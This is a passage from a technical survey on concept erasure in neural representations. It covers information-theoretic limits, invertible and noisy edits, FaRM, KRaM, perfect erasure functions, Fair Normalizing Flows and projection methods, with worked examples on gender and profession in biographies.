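The provider could tell which policy a document belonged to without any pairs. Ordinary clustering grouped the stored vectors by policy almost perfectly, with agreement scores of 0.97 to 1.00 on a scale where 0 is chance. The unprotected embeddings scored about 0. Embeddings tend to lie around a common average, and each secret map moves that average to a different place, so each policy forms its own cluster. If the policy is the concept A, the maps added information about A to vectors that barely contained any before, rather than erasing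 it.

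## Maps that are invertible in theory but not in practice

An invertible edit preserves all information about a concept as long as the computer carries it out exactly. But computers round their results, and some systems add noise on purpose. Rounding and noise can both destroy information, and an invertible edit made beforehand can determine how much of the lost information is about the concept.

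### Shrinking a component, then adding noise

Suppose the concept to be removed is one component of a representation, X, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. An edit multiplies X by 0.01, as the weakened projection with α = 0.99 does, and dividing by 0.01 undoes it. Gaussian noise N, independent of X, is then added, so an observer sees Z = 0.01X + N.

For someone who knows X, the only uncertainty left in Z is the noise, so I(Z;X) = h(Z) − h(N). The differential entropy of a Gaussian variable with variance v is ½ log₂(2πev), and the variances of signal and noise add up. Therefore

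I(Z;X) = ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance).

After the shrinking, the signal variance is 0.01² = 0.0001.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Information without shrinking | Information after shrinking to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | unlimited |
| 0.001 | 9.97 bits | 3.33 bits |
| 0.1 | 3.33 bits | 0.007 bits |

In the top row there is no noise, so shrinking the component removes no information, as the theorem about invertible maps implies. Noise of 0.1 without shrinking leaves 3.33 bits, so bringing the information close to zero takes both steps, with the shrinking first. If the noise enters first, the edit shrinks it along with the signal, and 3.33 bits remain.

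A yes-or-no concept behaves similarly. If X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the edit turns it into 0.01 or −0.01, and the best guess of X is the sign of Z. This guess is almost always right when the noise is 0.001, but is right only 54.0% of the time when the noise is 0.1.

### What rounding does

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Scaling down a value that has its own coordinate therefore loses almost no information. For example, with three significant digits, dividing 1.23 by 100 gives 0.0123, which keeps all three digits.

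The loss comes from adding the shrunk number to a larger one. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* that computers make rounding errors when they add numbers of different scales. Suppose a representation stores the sum and the difference of two components, 5.67 and the shrunk 0.0123. The exact values, 5.6823 and 5.6577, round to 5.68 and 5.66. Half their difference is 0.01, and dividing by 0.01 to undo the shrinking gives 1 instead of 1.23.

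Real formats are more precise than this. The table gives rough figures for a component that an edit shrinks to 1% of its original size and then adds to a known number between 1 and 2. The calculation treats the rounding error as Gaussian noise with the same variance, one-twelfth of the squared step size.

| Format | Step between neighbouring numbers | Information left |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.00000012 | about 18 bits |
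| 16-bit half precision | 0.00098 | about 5 bits |
| 16-bit bfloat16 | 0.0078 | about 2 bits |

Even in bfloat16, a format common in AI, the rounding step is smaller than the 0.02 gap between the two values of the yes-or-no concept, so ordinary rounding does not turn a 99% reduction into removal. That would take much stronger shrinking or much coarser rounding, like the rounding that made some hidden states identical in von Strauss's comparison.

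### How much an inverse magnifies errors

A function F has Lipschitz constant L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′. It never moves two points more than L times as far apart as they were. The inverse can have a constant of its own, L*. A rotation has L = L* = 1. Shrinking one direction to 1% and leaving the others alone has L = 1 and L* = 100.

Behrmann and colleagues show that if rounding changes the output by δ and computing the inverse adds a further error δ₂, the error in the reconstructed input is at most L*‖δ‖ + ‖δ₂‖, where L* is the largest factor by which the inverse can stretch the difference between two outputs. They call the inverse "exploding" when the factors by which it stretches small differences can become arbitrarily large.

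How easily this happens depends on how the network is built. i-RevNet uses additive coupling blocks, whose inverse only has to subtract what the block added. An affine coupling block also multiplies one half of its input, y, by a function of the other half, x. It computes y′ = y · g(x) + t(x), so its inverse has to divide by g(x). Behrmann and colleagues give an example with g = 0.1 and t ≈ 0.1235. After nine such blocks, the inputs y = 1 and y = 2 both end up near 0.1372, one billionth apart. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers in that range are about 15 billionths apart, so the computer will usually store the same number for both. Additive blocks would have kept the two inputs 1 apart.

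Additive blocks have an upper limit on L* that holds for all inputs, provided t has a Lipschitz constant, whereas affine blocks have no such limit. A third design, the invertible residual layer, computes x + g(x), where g has a Lipschitz constant L_g below 1. The layer's inverse has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(1 − L_g). The inverse has no simple formula, but *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025) reports that 10 to 20 rounds of repeated substitution usually recover the input with a small error.

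### Exploding inverses in trained networks

Behrmann and colleagues ran images forward and then backward through Glow, an image-generating network with affine blocks that had been trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The network reconstructed CIFAR-10 images accurately, with an average error of 0.00006. On other data, the inverse produced infinite values for 24.9% of images of places, 37.0% of textures, 38.9% of another photo collection and 100% of random-noise images. A network of invertible residual layers never produced infinite values.

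The inverse sometimes failed even on inputs close to the training data. A search for inputs that affine networks reconstruct badly found slightly altered photographs of faces that look the same as the originals but make the inverse fail. None of the failures was immediately apparent during training.

They also trained invertible networks to classify CIFAR-10 images. The smallest stretching factor in the table is for the direction that the network shrinks most, so a value of 0.01 would match the earlier example.

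| Blocks | Added penalty | Test accuracy | Smallest stretching factor | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | None | 89.73% | 0.061 | 0.043 |
| Affine | None | 89.07% | 0.0000000000019 | infinite |
| Affine | On stretching in both directions | 89.47% | 0.096 | 0.00096 |
| Affine | Small share of the image-generation loss | 89.71% | 0.035 | 0.0013 |

The affine network nearly deleted a direction, even though it wasn't trained to. The classification objective doesn't reward a stable inverse, so training can shrink directions that aren't needed for classification. Either penalty fixed the problem without lowering accuracy. Additive networks were more stable, but their inverses also exploded when Behrmann and colleagues trained them as image generators with only an adversarial loss.

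Recent image generators have a similar problem. *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 reconstructs images less accurately where its mapping from noise to images magnifies small changes more.

An exploding inverse is weak evidence that a concept has gone. The shrunk direction may be unrelated to the concept. For example, a network could shrink the direction for profession and leave the one for gender unchanged. The inverse formula may also overflow on distinct outputs that a probe or a search over candidate inputs can still tell apart. *Inverting Neural Networks* (2026) describes an inverter that ignores the most strongly shrunk directions once the ratio of the largest to the smallest stretching factor passes a limit such as 100. This inverter would discard a component shrunk to 0.5% of its original size, even though a probe could read it by using a larger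 weight.

An error that no inverse can avoid would be stronger evidence. If two inputs produce the same stored output, any inverse must return the same answer for both, so its error on at least one of them is at least half the distance between them. *Average Kernel Sizes* (2025) studies bounds of this kind on the average and worst-case error, and notes that they also apply to neural networks.

### How FaRM and KRaM erase a concept

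Saillenfest and Lemberger criticize two erasure methods for using invertible functions. These are FaRM, from *Learning Fair Representations via Rate Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022), and its successor KRaM, from *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023). Both methods train a neural network f to spread out the vectors that share a concept value, until the distances between vectors no longer indicate the concept.

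They measure spread by the rate-distortion function, roughly the number of bits needed to store a vector with an error of at most ε. For n vectors with d coordinates, stacked as the rows of a matrix Z, it is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(nε²)) ZZᵀ).

KRaM also uses a version R(Z|K), which multiplies each entry of ZZᵀ by a number K that expresses how similar the two concept labels are. For a concept like binary gender, K is 1 for two vectors of the same gender and 0 otherwise, so R(Z|K) measures the spread within each gender. Training maximizes

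R(Z|K) − λ|R(Z) − b|,

where b is the rate of the original vectors and λ sets the weight of the second term. Without that term, the whole cloud of vectors would expand and the two genders could stay in separate regions. Holding the total volume roughly constant forces each group to spread into the other's space.

For single numbers with mean zero and variance s², the rate is ½ log₂(1 + s²/ε²). This is the same formula as for the shrunk component, with ε in place of the noise. Differences between the genders that are much smaller than ε therefore hardly affect the objective, but an observer with more precise measurements could still use them.

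Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested FaRM and KRaM on GloVe word vectors. A nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender fell from 100% to 53.9% with FaRM and 52.6% with KRaM, where guessing would give about 50%. Saillenfest and Lemberger reimplemented both methods and applied them to BERT's vectors for short biographies. The probe's accuracy on gender was then 58.8% with FaRM and 56.4% with KRaM, compared with a baseline of 53.5%. Accuracy on the person's occupation fell from 80.0% to 55.6% and 51.4%, so the methods destroyed a lot of other usable information while leaving some about gender.

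### Are these networks really invertible?

The networks that Saillenfest and Lemberger describe are not invertible in general. If training made FaRM and KRaM only nearly non-invertible, as they say, the result would resemble the shrunk component, and its safety would depend on noise and rounding.

Their own versions use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, so (−1, 2) and (−3, 2) both become (0, 2). *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) proves that a ReLU layer merges some inputs whenever it has fewer than twice as many outputs as inputs. Twice as many can be enough, because the pair ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) preserves the size and sign of x. Later layers can't separate inputs that an earlier one has merged, so a ReLU network for 300-number GloVe vectors needs at least 600 units in its first layer to be invertible on the whole space.

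KRaM's original design merges some inputs with any continuous activation function. It ends with layer normalization, which subtracts the mean and so confines the outputs to a space with one dimension fewer. No continuous function can map a space into one of lower dimension without merging points, by a theorem of topology. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call the erasure function a "bijective mapping" when they pair each vector with its edited version to compare their neighbours, but this pairing doesn't require the function to have an inverse.

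In exact arithmetic, a network removes information from a set of inputs only if it merges some of the inputs that actually occur. KRaM may merge points that correspond to no word while keeping all 150,000 words in the GloVe collection distinct. The low probe accuracy would then mean that the information was hidden rather than removed. The same can happen with the projections that Saillenfest and Lemberger prefer, which are non-invertible by design but need not merge any two words. Their objection is partly right, because nothing in FaRM's or KRaM's training guarantees that words of different gender end up with the same vector.

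*Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming* (Cui, Bertalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to check whether a particular ReLU network is invertible within a region of inputs. The method searches the region for the two inputs with the same output that are farthest apart. If the distance between them is zero, the network is invertible there. The search is exact, but it needs two binary variables for every input and hidden unit, so a network with 300 inputs and three hidden layers of 300 units would need 2,400.

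The objection that a map is invertible only in theory does apply to networks with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of replacing them with 0. Puthawala and colleagues note that a leaky ReLU layer is always injective if its weight matrix has full rank, but may be unstable if the factor is close to zero. With a factor of 0.01, leaky ReLU shrinks every negative number as in the earlier example.

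### Fewer dimensions, fewer bits?

KRaM's outputs for GloVe had rank 246, meaning that they varied in only 246 of the original 300 dimensions. The results of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues show that the 54 missing dimensions are weak evidence that information about gender was lost. In the table, INLP and RLACE are linear methods, and KCE is a nonlinear extension of RLACE.

| Method | Dimensions left | Accuracy of a nonlinear probe for gender |
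|---|---|---|
| RLACE | 300 | 95.5% |
| KRaM | 246 | 52.6% |
| INLP | 210 | 86.3% |
| KRaM with a linear map | 130 | 67.0% |
| KCE | 100 | 63.5% |

KRaM kept more dimensions than three of the other methods and revealed the least about gender.

With exact real numbers, the number of dimensions doesn't limit information. One can store two numbers in one by alternating their digits, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324. This also works for numbers with infinitely many digits, as long as one fixes a single way of writing each number. The map is not continuous, so it doesn't contradict the theorem from topology.

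Computers, however, store numbers with limited precision. If two numbers have k digits each, the combined number needs 2k, so a computer that keeps only k must drop half of them. A vector of d coordinates with b bits each can hold at most d × b bits. For a 300-number GloVe vector in 32-bit format, the limit is 9,600 bits, but identifying one of 150,000 words takes only about 17.2. One 32-bit coordinate could do that, but one 16-bit coordinate could not, because it has only 65,536 possible values. Either could hold the one bit needed for binary gender. Reducing dimensions or precision therefore guarantees the removal of a binary concept only when no bits are left.

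### When near-removal is good enough

A small remainder can be acceptable if someone can prove an upper limit on it. A probe can't provide one, because its result is a lower bound on the information. The noise calculation can. Let W be the part of the representation that the edit leaves alone, and let independent Gaussian noise enter the shrunk component after the edit. Then for any concept A,

I(Z;A) ≤ I(W;A) + ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance).

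The bound holds even if the component isn't Gaussian, because a Gaussian signal carries the most information through Gaussian noise for a given variance. If W reveals nothing about gender, shrinking the component to 1% and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves at most 0.0072 bits of information about gender. If the two genders are equally common, this limits any classifier to about 55% accuracy. If W does reveal gender, the first term remains no matter how strong the noise is.

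An accuracy limit of 55% may be good enough for a screening system that sees each applicant once, but it is much less reassuring if an observer can obtain the same vector repeatedly with fresh noise. Averaging 10,000 copies reduces the noise from 0.1 to 0.001, which recovers the 3.33 bits of the first example. The system should therefore draw the noise once for each vector and store only the noisy vector.

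A limit on average information can also fail to protect unusual people. Suppose the component is 100 for one person in 10,000 and 0 for everyone else, so its variance is again about 1. After the edit, that person's value is 1, which is ten times the standard deviation of the noise, so anyone can pick them out. The average information is only about 0.0015 bits because these people are rare.

With a learned nonlinear edit there may be no single shrunk component whose variance one could measure. A large Lipschitz constant for the inverse is no substitute, since it shows only that some inputs end up close together, whatever their concept values. A useful bound has to compare inputs with different values. Suppose one can match the two equally common classes so that each input has a partner in the other class, and the edited vectors of partners are never more than r apart. If Gaussian noise with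 standard deviation σ then enters every coordinate, no classifier can be right more often than

Φ(r/(2σ)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below t. With r = 0.02 and σ = 0.1 this gives 54.0%, as for the yes-or-no concept. If r = 0, partners have the same edited vector, and the limit is 50% even without noise.

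## Which inputs a removal method must merge

A fixed edit that adds no noise can lower the information about a concept only if it merges inputs. But many edits merge inputs and still leave the concept fully readable, so whether an edit lowers the information depends on which inputs it merges.

### The merging condition

For a fixed function Z = f(X), the proof of the data-processing inequality gives the exact loss of information about the concept:

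I(X;A) − I(Z;A) = I(X;A|Z).

The right-hand side is an average over the outputs. The term for an output z is zero exactly when all inputs that f sends to z give the same probabilities for the concept. A deterministic map therefore lowers the information about A if and only if it merges two inputs x and x′ that can both occur and for which p(a|x) differs from p(a|x′). With continuous vectors, such merges must also affect a set of inputs with probability above zero.

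Merging two inputs removes more information about an attribute when the attribute's probability differs more between them. For example, if two equally common biographies belong to a woman with probabilities 90% and 10%, an observer who sees either one has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about gender. After the merge, the uncertainty is 1 bit, so the merge removes 0.531 bits of information whenever one of the two occurs. If the probabilities were 90% and 80%, the merge would remove only 0.014 bits.

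Perfect removal requires more than one suitable merge. The output z must have the same distribution p(z|a) for every concept value a. Equivalently, p(a|z) must equal the overall probability p(a) for every z. Each group of merged inputs must therefore have the same mix of concept values as the whole population. If half of all biographies are women's, a biography that is 90% likely to be a woman's must share its output with biographies that are more likely to be men's.

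The four equally likely biographies used earlier show the difference. All the edits in the table are deterministic.

| Edit | Information about gender, I(Z;A) | Information about the input, I(Z;X) |
|---|---|---|
| Permute the four vectors | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Merge the two men, and merge the two women | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Merge the two nurses only | 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Merge the two nurses, and merge the two surgeons | 0 bits | 1 bit |

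Merging inputs within each gender discards the profession and keeps the gender, yet it is just as irreversible as merging across genders and loses just as much information about the input. An edit can therefore have no inverse, or lose a certain number of bits, without removing the concept.

### The cost of perfect removal

As the bound used earlier implies, an edit that removes a concept perfectly can keep at most H(X|A) bits about the input. To derive this limit, count the information that Z carries about X and A together in two ways:

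I(Z;X) + I(Z;A|X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A).

The term I(Z;A|X) is zero because the edit uses only X, and I(Z;A) is zero because the removal is perfect. This leaves

I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|A) = H(X|A) − H(X|Z,A) ≤ H(X|A).

The original representation holds H(X) bits, so perfect removal loses at least H(X) − H(X|A) = I(X;A) bits. An edit loses exactly this minimum when H(X|Z,A) = 0, which means that anyone who has both the output and the concept value can reconstruct the input. A deterministic edit meets this condition if it merges only inputs from different classes, which makes it a class-wise invertible map. For the four biographies, the output can keep at most 1 bit, and merging the nurses with each other and the surgeons with each other achieves this maximum.

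The ceiling limits only how many bits an edit can keep, whatever those bits are about. Suppose an edit merges the male nurse with the female surgeon, and the male surgeon with the female nurse. This edit also removes gender perfectly and keeps 1 bit about the input. But each output stands for one nurse and one surgeon, so it reveals nothing about the profession. A screening system could use the remaining bit only if it also knew the applicant's gender.

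### Perfect erasure functions

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* turns the equality condition into a three-step method. The method assumes that there are finitely many representations and that none occurs in two classes. X then determines the class, so the edit doesn't need the label as an input.

1. Estimate how probable each representation is within its class.
2. Check whether the classes have the same list of probabilities, apart from the order.
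3. If they do, choose a common output distribution Q with that list, and within each class send every representation to an output of the same probability.

The paper calls the result a perfect erasure function. Within each class, the function is a bijection, so the output and the class together determine the input. The outputs have the same probabilities Q in every class, so the output alone reveals nothing about the class.

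A deterministic edit can reach the ceiling if and only if the classes have matching lists of probabilities. A map that is invertible within a class only renames that class's inputs, so it leaves the list unchanged. If the lists differ at the start, they still differ after the edit, so some outputs are more common in one class than in another.

When the classes have the same size and every representation in a class is equally likely, any pairing of representations across the classes satisfies the conditions, and the paper allows a random one. With the biographies, a random pairing would preserve the profession half the time and make it unreadable the other half. A designer who knows what the representations will be used for should choose a pairing that suits that use.

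In tests on artificial three-dimensional vectors, with 10,000 samples per class, perfect erasure functions kept as much information as is possible with the concept erased when the classes had matching distributions. The linear methods INLP and LEACE kept a lot of information about the input but left the concept readable, while FaRM and KRaM removed the concept along with much of the other information. The artificial data satisfied the assumptions of perfect erasure by design. In tests on removing gender from GloVe word vectors and religion from OpenAI embeddings of online comments, perfect erasure functions leaked less information about the concept than the other methods and kept about as much other information as the other nonlinear methods. But they relied on estimating the distribution of vectors with up to 3,072 coordinates from a limited sample, and their guarantee holds only to the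 extent that this estimate is accurate.

### When the class distributions differ

Suppose instead that half of the men are nurses, but three quarters of the women are. Men and women are still equally common. The class distributions are now (½, ½) and (¾, ¼), and the ceiling is

H(X|A) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.811 ≈ 0.906 bits.

A deterministic edit can't keep any of this. Every output must receive the same share of the men as of the women. A group of male biographies can contain 0, ½ or 1 of the men, and a group of female biographies can contain 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 of the women. Only 0 and 1 appear in both lists, so all four biographies must go to the same output.

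An edit that makes random choices can send the same biography to different outputs. For unequal classes, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* fixes a common output distribution Q and looks for a coupling between each class and Q, which is a table of how much of each input's probability goes to each output. The best coupling has the lowest entropy, which roughly means that it splits inputs as little as possible. Finding it is NP-hard, but a fast approximate method comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum. With Q = (½, ½), both male biographies keep their own outputs, the female surgeon always joins the male surgeon, and the female nurse joins the male nurse two thirds of the time and the surgeons otherwise. This edit keeps 0.656 bits, compared with 0.561 bits for Q = (¾, ¼).

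No deterministic edit can reach the ceiling when the class distributions differ, but random edits can do better by using more outputs. The paper's claim that no edit can reach it is therefore too broad. *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations* (Coban, Shkel and Telatar, 2026) lists one case where the ceiling is always reachable as that in which the concept is a function of the representation. *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access* (Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2022) also notes that known bounds on what perfect removal can keep are tight in this case.

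A simple construction with decoys reaches the ceiling. Publish every biography together with a decoy of the other gender, drawn at random from that gender's usual distribution, and always list the man first. Each pair is then equally likely whether the man or the woman is real, so the pair reveals nothing about the gender. Someone who knows the gender can pick out the real biography, so H(X|Z,A) = 0 and the edit keeps the full 0.906 bits. Three outputs are enough to do the same:

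| Biography | Overall probability | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male nurse | 1/4 | always | never | never |
| Male surgeon | 1/4 | never | half the time | half the time |
| Female nurse | 3/8 | two thirds of the time | one third of the time | never |
| Female surgeon | 1/8 | never | never | always |

Among both men and women, outputs 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼. Output 1 always means a nurse and output 3 always means a surgeon, but output 2 is equally likely to mean a male surgeon or a female nurse. The best guess at the profession is therefore right 87.5% of the time, compared with 100% from the original biographies.

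Any classifier that uses a perfectly erased representation must label the same share of men and women as nurses. The true shares are 50% and 75%, so its error rates for the two genders add up to at least 25%, or 12.5% on average. No edit that fully erases gender can lower this minimum, because it comes from the link between gender and profession in the population.

The same link also weakens the protection. Someone who sees output 2 and learns from another source that the applicant is a nurse knows that she is a woman. Perfect removal makes Z independent of A, but Z can still give information about A to an observer who knows something else about the person.

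### When the representation only hints at the concept

X determined the concept in all the edits so far, but many real texts give only partial evidence of it. In the simplest case, X is a single fair bit that agrees with the concept A 90% of the time. The ceiling H(X|A) is then 0.469 bits, but an edit that uses only X can't keep any information about X while removing the concept.

To see why, let q₀ and q₁ be the probabilities that the edit produces a given output z when X is 0 and when X is 1. The edit produces z with probability 0.9q₀ + 0.1q₁ when the concept is 0 and 0.1q₀ + 0.9q₁ when it is 1. Perfect removal requires these to be equal, so q₀ = q₁. This holds for every z, so the output is independent of X.

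An edit that also uses the concept label can keep a little information about X. It outputs X whenever X disagrees with the concept, and in one ninth of the cases where they agree. Otherwise it outputs a third symbol. For both concept values, it outputs 0 and 1 with probability 0.1 each and the third symbol with probability 0.8. The edit reveals X in a fifth of cases, so it keeps 0.2 bits. This is the maximum, which Coban and colleagues prove is H(X) − r·H(A) for concepts with two values, where r is the total variation distance between the two class distributions (here 0.8).

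Zamani and colleagues treat edits with and without access to the label as separate problems, and access to the label can only help. The difference is largest for continuous data. *On Perfect Privacy* (2017) shows that if the data and the private variable are jointly Gaussian and correlated at all, a useful edit can remove the private variable perfectly when it has access to both, but not when it has access to the data alone.

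The prospects are better when the data have many possible values. *Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (2017) gives an exact condition for when an edit can reveal something useful while revealing nothing private. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses this work to show that such an edit always exists when there are more possible representations than concept values. But the edit may reveal only a small part of the useful information that the ceiling allows.

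### Fair Normalizing Flows

*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) uses a separate invertible neural network for each of two groups. A person in group a with features x gets the representation z = f_a(x). Training makes the distributions of the two groups' representations as similar as possible while keeping the representations useful for a prediction task.

Their example has points in the plane. Group 0 forms two round clouds centred on (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and group 1 forms two centred on (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The task is to predict whether a point's coordinates have the same sign. The edit

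z = (−1)ᵃx

leaves group 0 alone and reverses both signs in group 1. Both groups now occupy the upper two clouds with the same distribution, so z reveals nothing about the group. The task is still easy, because points whose coordinates have the same sign almost always end up on the right.

As with the biographies, the wrong matching would ruin the result. Reversing only the second coordinate in group 1 would also make the distributions equal. But each cloud would then mix points whose coordinates have the same sign from one group with points whose coordinates have different signs from the other, so nobody could do the task from z alone.

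On real data the distributions never match exactly. Balunović and colleagues measure the remaining difference by the statistical distance Δ. For any adversary that guesses the group from z, take the share of group 1 that it assigns to group 1 and subtract the share of group 0 that it wrongly assigns to group 1. Δ is the largest such difference that any adversary can achieve. If the groups are equally common, an adversary's accuracy is half of one plus this difference, so no adversary can be right more often than

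(1 + Δ)/2.

The limit is 50% at Δ = 0 and 100% at Δ = 1, and it applies to every adversary, whatever its architecture or computing power. By contrast, Balunović and colleagues found that adversaries outside the family used in training could break rival methods on census data.

The best adversary compares the density of z in each group and picks the group with the higher density. These densities are hard to calculate for an ordinary network, because many inputs may lead to the same z, and one must add up all their contributions. In an invertible network, only one input per group can lead to a given z, so the change-of-variables formula used earlier gives each density. Invertibility therefore makes the remaining leak measurable. One can estimate Δ by running the best adversary on a sample. About 87,000 people from each group are enough for an estimate that, with 95% confidence, is no more than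 0.01 too low.

The formula requires the density of the original features in each group, which in practice has to be estimated. Balunović and colleagues prove that if the estimate for each group has a total absolute error below ε/2, the true Δ exceeds the calculated one by at most ε. The invertible networks don't magnify this error, for the same reason that they leave mutual information unchanged. But ε is usually unknown. The neural networks that Balunović and colleagues trained as adversaries stayed below the calculated limit on real data, which supports the limit but doesn't prove it, since a stronger adversary might have done better. Their datasets also had only a few features, and they had dropped some of these to make the densities easier to estimate. They acknowledge that the effects of poor estimates are largely unexplored, particularly for high-dimensional data, which would include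 most language-model representations.

One of the datasets, Health, contains medical records of more than 55,000 patients. The concept to remove was whether a patient was over 60, and the task was to predict a standard index of illness. A classifier trained on the original data made positive predictions for the two age groups at rates 39 percentage points apart. With Fair Normalizing Flows, the gap was 8 points and accuracy fell by 3.9%.

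In a further test on Health, they trained the networks for this task and then used the representations for a different one, predicting the patient's main medical condition. The statistical distance fell from 0.99 to 0.31, which lowered the limit on accuracy in guessing the age group from 99.5% to 65.5%. Accuracy in predicting the condition stayed at 73.8% for one condition and fell from 75.4% to 73.1% for another. The representations remained useful for the new task because the networks discard nothing within an age group.

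Accuracy fell much more on Crime, a dataset about American communities with race as the concept. Reducing Δ from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered accuracy from 85% to 69%. One value of the label occurs in 71% of one group but only 18% of the other. As with the unequal professions, no representation can make the groups indistinguishable and still accurately predict a label that differs so much between them.

When data can take only finitely many values, a designer doesn't need to train a network. Balunović and colleagues prove that the best pair of bijections ranks the inputs in each group by probability and matches those of equal rank. For the distributions (½, ½) and (¾, ¼), this gives Δ = ¼, so an adversary can guess gender correctly at most 62.5% of the time. The edit keeps 0.954 bits about the input and leaks 0.049 bits about gender, so a designer who can accept that small leak doesn't need random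 choices.

### A conditional autoencoder

Fair Normalizing Flows needs the group label of every new person. Simai and colleagues use the label only in training. Their encoder computes the edited representation Z from X alone, and a decoder estimates X from Z and the concept value. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the statistical dependence between Z and the concept, measured by the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). With suitable settings, HSIC is zero only when Z and the concept are independent.

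The decoder checks the condition for reaching the ceiling. If it reconstructs X perfectly from Z and A, then H(X|Z,A) = 0. If Z is also independent of A, it follows that

I(Z;X) = H(X|A),

the most that any edit can keep under perfect removal. Simai and colleagues' theorem also assumes that X is an injective function of the concept and a second variable U, which contains everything else and is independent of the concept. In this case H(X|A) = H(U), so the edit keeps everything except the concept.

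The independence of U and A is a strong assumption. It would hold for the original four biographies, where U is the profession, but not if women are nurses more often than men are. Because the encoder is deterministic, it can't satisfy both conditions in the second case. Simai and colleagues call the assumption idealized and tested violations of it in a simulation. U consisted of three numbers, and they gradually made the concept depend more on the first. A probe's accuracy on the concept stayed near chance throughout, and the other two numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable. The encoder unavoidably lost more of the first number as this dependence grew.

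They also tested the method on BERT's vectors for short biographies. A new nonlinear probe identified gender with about 56% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. Profession accuracy was about 74%, down from 80.5% with the original vectors. At a similar level of gender leakage, the rival method Obliviator had a profession accuracy of 56%, or 61% when it used the profession labels in training. The reported figures come from the best of five training runs.

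These results show near-perfect but incomplete removal. On two datasets of tweets with dialect as the concept, Simai and colleagues applied a permutation test, which compares the measured dependence with the dependence measured after randomly shuffling the labels. With 1,000 examples at a time, the test detected no dependence in 20 attempts. With 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 attempts on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other, when about one would be expected by chance.

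Another experiment compares the autoencoder with invertible edits. Both change hidden states of the language model Qwen2.5-7B to make toxic prompts look harmless, and new probes are then trained to detect the original toxicity. After an affine edit called MiMiC, a probe was right 71.3% of the time. Applying the inverse of MiMiC raised this to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unedited states. After the autoencoder, which has no inverse to apply, a probe was right 77.1% of the time. The autoencoder therefore looks worse than MiMiC before MiMiC is inverted, but better afterwards. Its 77.1% is still far above the 50% expected from a coin flip, although the topic of a prompt alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy.

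### Why the invertible branches don't restore the concept

Perfect erasure functions and Fair Normalizing Flows use only invertible maps within each class, yet they can lower the mutual information between the representation and the concept to zero. This is consistent with the theorem that invertible maps preserve mutual information, because the edit as a whole isn't invertible. The map from the pair (X, A) to the pair (Z, A) is invertible, but (Z, A) still includes the concept label A. The information is lost when the edit keeps Z and discards A. Every z then has one possible origin in each class, and nothing in z indicates which inverse to use.

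Applying both inverses doesn't help the observer either. In the example with z = (−1)ᵃx, an observer who sees (3, 3) knows that the original was (3, 3) or (−3, −3). The two were equally likely, so the observer has an even chance of guessing right.

Someone who already knows the label can choose the right inverse and recover the whole input. Balunović and colleagues used this to find out what would have changed a law-school admissions model's decisions to reject applicants. They moved each rejected applicant's representation to the nearest accepted region and inverted it. The resulting entrance test scores were higher than the actual ones by an average of 4.2 points for non-white applicants and 7.7 points for white applicants. But the same property means that these edits protect only the concept. An employer who knows an applicant's gender from her name could reconstruct everything else in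 the original representation.

Mistakes in the label can also reveal group membership. If the system wrongly treats a member of group 1 as group 0, it leaves the signs unchanged, and the point stays in the lower half of the plane, where no correctly labelled person appears. If mislabelling is more common in one group, a point in the lower half is evidence that the person belongs to that group.

A more serious limitation is that the edit can merge real inputs with ones that do not occur. For each community in the Crime data, Balunović and colleagues calculated the community in the other group that would have the same representation, and they note that it is usually not in the dataset. An observer who has the networks and a list of the real communities can therefore apply both inverses, check which result is on the list, and read the group as easily as before the edit. The bound (1 + Δ)/2 still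 holds for someone who knows only the two densities and sees a new case drawn from them.

Text representations have the same weakness. Simai and colleagues' encoder compresses BERT's 768 numbers to 512, but it may still give every real biography a different code. An observer who can run BERT and the encoder on candidate biographies could look for one whose code matches, as in the attacks on hidden states. To protect the concept from this observer as well, the edit would have to give real biographies of men and women the same codes, or add enough noise to make the codes indistinguishable.

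## Erasure by projection and related non-invertible edits

Matching two classes input by input requires good estimates of their distributions, which are hard to get for a language model's representations. Most erasure methods delete directions instead, which is simpler. Deleting a direction merges all vectors that differ only along it, so these edits are non-invertible, as any edit that removes information without adding noise must be. Whether they also remove the concept depends on which directions they delete. Some methods delete hundreds of directions and still leave the concept partly readable.

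### Deleting the direction a probe uses

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, gets its directions from linear probes. For a concept with two values, each round has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe on the current vectors. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Replace every x by x − (wᵀx / wᵀw)w, which deletes the component along w.
3. Train a new probe on the result. If it beats chance, start another round.

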